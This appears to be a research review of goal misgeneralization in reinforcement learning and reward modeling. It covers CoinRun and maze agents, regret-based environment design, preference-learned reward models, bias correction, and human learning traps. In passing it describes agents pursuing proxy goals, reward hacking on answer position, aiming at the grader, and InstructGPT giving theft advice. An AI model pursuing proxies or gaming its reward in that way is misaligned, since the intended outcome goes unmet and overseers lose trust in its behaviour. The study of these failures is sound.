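| Coin in the middle, agent takes it | 10 | 0 |
| Coin in the middle, agent runs past it to the end | 0 | 10 |

Only the first two kinds of episode occur in ordinary training, and in both the rewards are equal. Let D be the record of N episodes, with trajectory τᵢ and reward rᵢ in episode i. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the record favours one reward over the other, is

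P(D | coin) / P(D | end) = Πᵢ P(rᵢ | τᵢ, coin) / P(rᵢ | τᵢ, end) = 1ᴺ = 1

The probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel out because they depend only on what it has observed so far. Even a billion episodes would therefore provide no evidence on the question. If the designer reran the training with the same random seed but attached the reward to the end of the level instead of the coin, the algorithm would receive the same numbers throughout and produce the same agent.

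Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning. If someone's behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, an observer can't tell which one the person is pursuing until the two call for different actions. In CoinRun the learner faces the same ambiguity about its own reward, because two different goals call for the same actions during training.

Since the training data fit both the intended goal and the proxy, which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco et al. expect agents to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or when they achieve it more often and so get more frequent guidance from it.

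A single agent can learn two different proxies. Langosco's agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest when the agent stood beside the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases it kept going right and passed through. Training had never separated moving right, touching the wall and getting the coin.

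The CoinRun agent chooses its own actions and learns from them how far it can jump and what kills it, but none of those actions can move the coin.

### What practice needs in order to correct a goal

A simple calculation shows when self-generated data can favour the intended goal. Call an episode informative if the agent does something in it that the intended goal and the proxy would reward differently. Let α be the share of episodes that are informative, and c the share of those in which the feedback favours the intended goal. Suppose a learner compares the two goals and assumes that feedback favours the right one with probability q. After N episodes, the log odds in favour of the intended goal have changed on average by

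N × α × (2c − 1) × log(q / (1 − q))

With q = 0.9 and α = 0.001, 10,000 episodes include about ten informative ones. If the feedback is right in all ten, the odds in favour of the intended goal rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or more than three billion. If it is right in only four, the odds fall by a factor of 81, and further practice with feedback at that accuracy lowers them more. If α is zero, no episodes are informative and the odds don't change.

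So practice can correct an agent's goal only if its actions can distinguish between the candidate goals, they do so often enough, and the feedback on those occasions reflects the intended goal.

In ordinary CoinRun, the agent's actions can't even separate the goals. The same was true in training for the sphere-visiting agent that later followed its partner into repeated penalties. That agent could have left its partner during training and tried another order, but the partner was always right, so the agent would only have learned that leaving was a bad idea. Its actions could have separated the goals only if someone else had supplied a partner that was wrong.

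### How often is often enough

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in Langosco's agents, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and their agents then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco's team trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often outside the corner by then. It's therefore hard to say in advance how much variation a task needs.

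Part of the difficulty is that reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, and an agent loses little reward by pursuing a proxy that seldom fails. If the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average. If at most a share ε of the training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. The paper proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

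Shah and colleagues describe a case where this happens even though the rewards identify the goal. Their agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

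The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were by then useless. It ended up with more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The misgeneralization was only partial, since the agent trained on shorter episodes still favoured apples to some extent.

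Unlike the CoinRun agent's training data, this agent's data made the reward easy to identify, since apples had earned points and shields never had. But a habit of collecting shields barely lowered the agent's score in the first 25 steps, so training put little pressure on the agent to drop it. More 25-step episodes would hardly have helped, because each agent trained for at least three billion steps and its performance had levelled off by then. Lengthening the episodes to 100 steps did help. Agents trained on these longer episodes encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

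Langosco's team found something similar with keys and chests. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

### When the agent never stops learning

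All these agents had stopped learning by the time of the test. An agent that kept learning might run into its own mistakes and correct them. Shah and colleagues tested this with an agent that earned a point for every tree it chopped down, in a world that never reset. New trees grew faster when more were standing. With five of the ten trees left, the chance of a new one at each step was about 22%, and with none left it was one in a million.

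At first the agent wasn't skilled enough to run out of trees, so chopping faster always earned more reward. Everything it had experienced was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once it became good enough to clear the land, it did so in most copies of the world, and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when there were few of them, the trees grew back, and its reward recovered.

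This agent did correct its goal by acting. Its own behaviour led to a situation where the two goals required different actions, and the reward there was accurate. But it got this evidence by causing the harm that pursuing the right goal would have avoided. When the minimum growth rate was set to zero, the trees never grew back, so the agent could not use what it had learned.

### Feedback that favours the proxy

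The reward in the coin and tree experiments was correct everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there.

Shah and colleagues discuss a possible example in InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences. The model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It may have trained mostly on harmless questions, for which the goal "give an informative answer" works as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". That would be goal misgeneralization, and more training questions about theft might have corrected it. But the developers had told the model's raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the raters may have preferred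 the harmful answer. In that case, more questions about theft would have strengthened the proxy. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, with some raters on each side, which would put c near one half.

The agent can also learn to aim at whatever produces the feedback, such as the grader, rather than at what the feedback is supposed to measure.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that an agent generalized correctly to the coin without feedback in distinguishing situations. The agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the right, then continued to learn on test levels without any reward information. Unlabelled levels can't replace that feedback, because they can show that the coin and the end of the level are separate things but not which of the two the designer wants. The preference for the coin must therefore have come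 from the method itself, which would presumably do badly if the designer had wanted the agent to reach the end.

### What a theorem about causal models leaves open

An agent that copes with many changes to its world might seem bound to have understood it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a version of this claim. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, whose value depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Somebody then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. With σ for the intervention, π_σ for the agent's policy and π*_σ for the best one, a regret of at most δ means that

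E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

If this holds for every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero when the agent is optimal.

The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an ice cream seller can open the cart or stay at home. Opening earns 1 if it is sunny and loses 1 if it isn't, so the seller should open if the chance of sun is more than one half. To infer the chance of sun from the seller's choices, an observer proposes an intervention that makes the sky cloudy with probability m and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The observer raises m until the seller would stay at home. If that happens at m = 0.375,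 the natural chance of sun must be 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. With more variables, the same method recovers which variables affect which.

The calculation only works because the observer knows what the seller stands to gain and lose. If the seller lost only 0.5 on a cloudy day, it would be worth opening whenever the chance of sun was above one third. The same change of mind at m = 0.375 would then imply a natural chance of sun of about 0.53. An observer can therefore work out the seller's beliefs from its choices only if the seller's goal is already known. Richens and Everitt say that they assume knowledge of the utility function and don't consider changes to it.

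So the theorem doesn't show that a robust agent has the goal its designer intended. Suppose one seller wants to sell ice cream and another, like the second cart program, wants a crowd in shorts. If the town hands out free shorts on a cloudy day, the first seller stays at home and the second goes to work. Each may have zero regret by its own standard under every intervention, in which case the theorem implies that each has an exact causal model of whatever affects its utility. Measured by sales, the second seller has high regret, so the theorem doesn't apply.

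The theorem derives a causal model from good performance, but it doesn't explain how an agent comes to perform well by the intended standard, which is the question about goals. An agent with low regret by that standard under every intervention can't be pursuing the wrong goal in any way that matters under those interventions, but this assumes the good performance in question. For example, an agent that already goes for the coin wherever anyone puts it has no goal misgeneralization left to explain.

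A converse result in the same paper shows that, given an accurate causal model, one can work out good policies for any utility that depends on the variables in it. The model is therefore just as useful for a proxy as for the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly warns that better predictions can help an agent with a biased reward model plan for the wrong thing. Reward also doesn't guarantee a causal model, because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn one if its training data don't identify it.

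### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that take many steps and change the world as they go. Each agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. If it succeeds at a wide enough range of such goals, its policy determines an approximate model of what each action leads to. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that someone can extract from the policy. Then

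|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals must contain a model accurate to within about 0.11. With 201 sub-goals, the bound is about 0.05. An agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

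The extraction method gives the agent a choice of two goals and records which one it pursues, since a competent agent picks the more achievable one. In a small test world with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy. Planning uses the environment and the goal to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and the policy to look for the goal. Their own method uses the goal and the policy to find the environment, so the observer must again already know the goal. The result also assumes that the agent correctly adopts whatever goal it is given. The robot model failed to do this when it treated "red" as an instruction to move down.

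Later work still assumes that the agent is given a goal with its utility already specified. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The paper itself removes the requirement that the agent be told which environment it is in, and proves that the agent's memory must then hold that information whenever two environments require different actions.

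### Which goal training favours

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied which goal an agent is likely to learn when the data fit several goals. They used 108 agents in small mazes. Each maze contained one object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross, and the agent earned reward for reaching it. Twelve agents trained on a single kind of object. The other 96 trained in two stages, sometimes with the same kind of object in both.

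The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

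P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice about 90% of the time. This average covers 298 agents, including another 190 that had trained with different arrangements of objects.

The 90% shows that an agent's choices are consistent enough to speak of its preferences, not that those preferences can be predicted from its training. To predict them, Brown and Young built a separate model, which uses one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 88% of cases by one measure, and in 79% by another that leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The model's error was almost as low for training histories that weren't used to fit it.

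Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour, and the cross attracted them most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to other diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least effect. Earlier research had found that image-processing networks of this type tend to favour shape, but Langosco's maze agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the tendency isn't reliable.

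Agents also kept their early goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second round of training never rewarded it for either. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger at the expense of its preference for the new feature.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and every colour and shape starts with a value of zero. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's colour and shape equally until they add up to 1, and leaves all other values unchanged.

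| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already values a red cross at 0.5 because it is red. Training on red crosses adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and the cross shape. The cross shape therefore gets a value of 0.25, half of what it would have had without the earlier training. The agent now values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it would still choose the old goal over the new one. In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

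The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature, though a version of the model that left out the order did almost as well overall. A version that used only the last goal did much worse. These results come from one network design and one training algorithm in simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals, so the preference for crosses in particular may not carry over to other systems.

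The agents kept their early goals because they had no way to test them in the second round. The mazes in that round contained red crosses but no blue diamonds, so however much an agent explored, it could never learn that reaching a blue diamond no longer earned a reward. In Brown and Young's model, an unrewarded object loses value if it is in the maze during training, but the agents couldn't put one there themselves.

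## Which interventions separate the intended goal from its proxies

An agent loses little reward by following a proxy that rarely fails, so other improvements can matter more in training. If the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior in 1% of levels and the agent dies in 5%, learning to survive can add up to five times as much reward as learning the intended goal. Training may well end before the agent's goal changes.

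Designers can make situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy more common, but only for proxies they have thought of. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun, in which the right answer to every training question was option A and the model learned to aim for that position. With four options per question, shuffling them would move the right answer away from position A three times out of four, with almost no effort.

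### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the proxy. It uses the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, in each level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy and V is the expected reward.

In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A level doesn't distinguish the two goals if every policy that is ideal for reaching the corner is also ideal for reaching the cheese. A level is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner falls more than C short of the best possible reward for reaching the cheese. The table compares two imperfect mice when 1% of levels have the cheese far from the corner and finding it earns a reward of 1.

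| Mouse | Average regret in training | Largest regret in any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the cheese but fails 1% of the time in every level | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always runs to the corner | 0.01 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce either mouse, because both earn the same average reward in training. If a share β of the levels in deployment are C-distinguishing, the mouse with the wrong goal can lose more than βC in deployment.

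Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the policy's largest regret across all levels. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be optimal everywhere, so the smallest possible value is zero. A policy within ε of that value has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels it meets later, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound increases by that amount.

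Maximizing the lowest reward would not give the same protection. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy earns zero there, so the lowest reward is zero whatever the mouse does elsewhere. Regret in that maze is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so the maze has no effect on the minimax regret objective.

### Making rare levels common

The guarantee assumes a perfect search for the worst level. In practice, regret-based environment design uses a second program to search for levels with high regret while the agent trains. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors tested two versions. Prioritized level replay draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept.

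Suppose one random level in 1,000 distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and the program can store 200 levels. After 100,000 draws, it has seen about 100 such levels. If the agent is pursuing the proxy, these levels have high regret and can all be stored, which would raise their share from 0.1% of the levels drawn to 50% of those stored.

The researchers compared these methods with training on random levels in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to reach the dish. The third had keys and chests, with more chests than keys in ordinary levels and the reverse in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in the original supply ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

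To learn the right goal, agents trained on random levels needed the goal and its proxy to differ in about 10% of levels in the corner mazes and the mazes with keys and chests, and in about 1% of levels in the dish mazes. For Langosco's CoinRun agents, 2% was enough. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL was robust in all three kinds of maze even at one level in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact regret, calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm.

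Usually nobody knows the best possible reward, so the program has to estimate it. Abdel Sadek and his co-authors used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. With keys and chests, this made the estimated regret misleading, because an agent seldom does well by chance when there are few chests. ACCEL then did worse than training on random levels. Replay also can't help if the supply contains no distinguishing levels. ACCEL can, but only if its edits can create one, for instance by moving the cheese.

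Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why common estimates of regret miss rare, difficult levels. One estimate is high where the agent does better than it expected, but a difficult level usually makes it do worse. Another requires the agent to have succeeded on the level at least once. They instead look for points where the agent's value estimate was much higher than what followed. This improved every regret-based method they tried. They also built a generator that creates each maze while the agent explores it, which helped most in large mazes.

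Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve mazes, not which goals they had learned. One of their precautions could keep an agent from unlearning a wrong goal. To avoid training on impossible mazes, they gave a score of zero to any level the agent had never solved. A mouse that always ran to the corner might never find cheese placed elsewhere, and this rule would then discard the levels that could correct this behavior.

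In all these methods, the training procedure chooses the tests. The agent contributes only its failures, which show the procedure where to look.

### When the reward is also confused

Environment design needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels it finds. For many tasks nobody can write such a reward down, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences. Someone compares two examples of behaviour, A and B, and training adjusts the scores r to fit the choices:

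P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A reward model can itself learn a correlate of the preference instead of its cause. An agent that perfectly learned the goal specified by that reward model would still have the wrong goal.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested this with simulated robots. For each task, the researchers generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a robot on the model's scores. All figures in the table are percentages.

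| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the examples, so moving it further in that direction correlated with better feeding. The reward model gave higher scores the further the spoon went, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The robot trained on this reward model scored more than twice as high on it as a robot trained on the true reward, so it hadn't simply failed to learn.

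Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. With noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Missing information did more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either.

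In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tried to correct the robot's behaviour by collecting preferences about what it actually did. They took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old examples, retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still did well on test comparisons, but the robot still behaved badly. Tien and colleagues don't establish why. Each correction may have led the robot to some other behaviour that the reward model overrated.

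### Better questions and stated reasons

Choosing comparisons more carefully may help, but the evidence is modest. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In successful runs the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can achieve by stopping anywhere.

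The method picks the recorded run whose place in a ranking would be most informative for the reward model, then collects comparisons until it has found that place. Ranking 20 runs takes at most 69 comparisons and gives preferences for all 190 pairs.

In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the new method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning and 13.3 and 9.8 for two standard methods of choosing questions. Across six tasks, the standard methods were often no better than ordinary preference learning. The new method had the highest average on five of the six, but the statistical evidence is weak because there were only five runs per task. All the methods chose from existing recordings, so they could separate still water from success only if some recordings showed the agent stopped away from the goal.

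A person can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by giving a reason, without needing a situation that separates the goal from its proxy. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer robots that handled the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, but every preference came with the reason that the cube was larger.

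A language model turns the reason for a preference into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. Training makes the reward model base the preference on differences along that direction, and penalizes any other difference in score between the two examples. The table shows the reward model's percentage accuracy on the task of picking up the larger cube, judged from camera images after the colours were swapped.

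| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 17 | 53 |
| Preferences with reasons | 71 | 96 |

Reasons helped a great deal, and so did more varied tasks, because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. In a version without images, accuracy was 54% with preferences alone, 78% when a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, and 82% when all of them did. A program wrote these reasons, and they were always true. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them could be expensive.

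### Corrections that move the bias

Reward models for language have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard benchmark. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, favoured short ones and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

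Fein and colleagues could reduce some biases by intervening inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and removed the resulting direction p from the activity h:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This worked for length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It didn't work well for flattery or preferences for a particular model's style, which don't correspond to a single direction.

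Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's scores minus a length penalty. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When trained without the penalty, the model kept its original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

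A fixed set of test answers can't reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in it. The reason is that training changes which answers the model gives. In their setting, the best policy for a reward R is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

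where π₀ is the original model and β controls how closely the trained model must stay to it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is overconfident, and the reward model scores it 2 where ordinary answers get 1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96% of the trained model's answers are then overconfident. A test set of 1,000 original answers would contain about one.

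Lamparth and his co-authors prove that evaluators can separate the three outcomes by testing the trained model's answers and tracking several possible biases at once. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to separate the outcomes. Self-generated data are essential here because the fault appears in the trained model's own answers, but an outside judge still has to assess those answers.

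In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) intervene on the training answers instead. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers placed alongside an unrelated question and labelled as ties, to teach it not to reward length or layout alone. The method doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance.

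With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base, Srivastava and colleagues' method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added training examples reached 82.5%. With some base models, the new method did worse than the earlier one on difficult chat questions. When reward models were used to pick the best of 32 answers, a judge preferred the new model's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's choice 22% of the time, with the rest ties. This comparison is closer to the test that Lamparth and his co-authors recommend, though it doesn't measure whether other biases grew. The method also relies on the language model to identify which qualities matter, so a quality it misses may stay confused with its proxies.

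Such gains can be small in the trained model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model designed to separate causes from correlates raised accuracy on math problems by 1.5% on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% on unfamiliar ones. With the ordinary reward models, however, the true quality of the answers declined as training went on.

### Agents that ask for help

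An agent could also choose its own tests by recognizing unfamiliar situations and asking what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin always at the right. In 1,000 levels with the coin in random places, the agent could ask an expert to make individual decisions. The expert was another agent trained on such levels.

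In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unusually uncertain about its next action. These methods always did better than never asking, even when requests were rare. But the agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly became uncertain enough to ask after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had usually already made the mistake.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. This did better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features rather than the raw image. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and clearly better than asking when uncertain. Random requests probably helped because some came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

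To find out how much other methods could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. One saw the raw image, and it asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other saw only the agent's internal features, and it asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

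Trinh et al. conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn every reward without representing it. This makes goal misgeneralization especially hard for an agent to detect, because the feature that separates the two goals may be one the agent learned to ignore in training. The expert's help improved the agent's behaviour but didn't change its policy, so it didn't correct the agent's goal.

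*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for this problem in a range of environments. The agent has no access to the expert during training and must work out when to hand over control, with a penalty for each request.

### Who chooses the test and who pays for it

| Intervention | Who or what chooses the test | Who or what judges the result | Main cost or requirement |
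|---|---|---|---|
| Varying levels by hand | Designer | Reward function | Someone must suspect the proxy |
| Regret-based environment design | Training procedure | Reward function | A simulator that can produce distinguishing levels, and a good estimate of regret |
| Selected comparisons | Query algorithm | Person | Recordings that already separate the goals |
| Comparisons with reasons | Whoever assembles the pairs | Person | Extra effort, and reasons that are true |
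| Edited answers | Language model | Language model | A model that knows which qualities matter |
| Help during use | Agent | Expert | The expert's time, and an agent that notices the difference |

A better search makes it easier to find situations that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies, but it doesn't make those situations easier to judge. If a search raised the share of such situations among those judged from 1% to 50%, 20 judgements would provide as many informative answers as 1,000 did before. But if the judge is wrong about those situations more often than right, the agent would learn the proxy 50 times as fast.

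## How self-chosen data can preserve a false belief

An agent's own choices can make informative situations rarer, whereas a good search procedure makes them more common. An agent that wrongly believes an option is bad will avoid it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the belief. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls this a learning trap, a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience.

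Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, while the alternative always pays 0. The option pays 0.2 per try on average. If learners try it once and drop it for good after a loss, 40% of them will keep the false belief that it is worse than the alternative. Someone who watched 100 randomly chosen tries would have less than a 2% chance of seeing an overall loss.

Keeping a better record of results makes the problem worse. If learners keep a running total and quit as soon as it drops below zero, two-thirds of them eventually quit. Each further try is another chance for the total to fall below zero, and learners who quit see no new results that could change their minds.

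Mistakes in the other direction don't last, because a learner who happens to win at first with a bad option keeps playing and soon finds out that it is bad. Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their character or culture.

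Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that try an option less often when it looks poor, rather than quitting it. Suppose learners that win their first try make nine more, and those that lose make only one more. The winners' estimates then average 0.28 and the losers' −0.4. The average estimate across all learners is about 0.01, although the true value is 0.2 and every learner has read its results correctly.

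### Beekeepers who avoid harmless bees

A false belief can also persist without bad luck. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play beekeepers in an online game with deterministic outcomes. The bees varied in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern, and a bee was dangerous only if it had a particular pair of features, such as two legs and spots. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10 cents. A player stung by a spotted bee might conclude that all spotted bees were dangerous, avoid them, and never discover that the six-legged ones were harmless.

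One group found out what a hive held only if they tried to harvest from it, while the other group always found out. In a final test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so their choices weren't just more erratic. At the start they tried more hives than the second group did, so they didn't lack curiosity. Rich and Gureckis add that the simpler trap, with one risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

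The second group received more feedback than the first, and it also received feedback it hadn't chosen. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers simulated a learner that shifts its attention towards whichever features predict best. The learner fell into the trap when it received feedback only on what it tried, but developed no lasting bias when it received the same amount of feedback on bees picked at random, so the harm in this simulation came from choosing the data.

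In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used a similar game to test whether early experience matters. They changed the order of the first 24 bees for 456 people. The table shows the percentage of people who followed a one-feature rule in the final test.

| Early bees | Feedback on every bee | Feedback only after trying |
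|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| One harmless kind missing until after the dangerous bees | 8.0 | 42.7 |
| All harmless kinds before the first dangerous bee | 3.7 | 28.9 |

The misleading order did little harm to people who always got feedback. The order designed to prevent the trap did no better than a random one, so a good start doesn't reliably prevent it.

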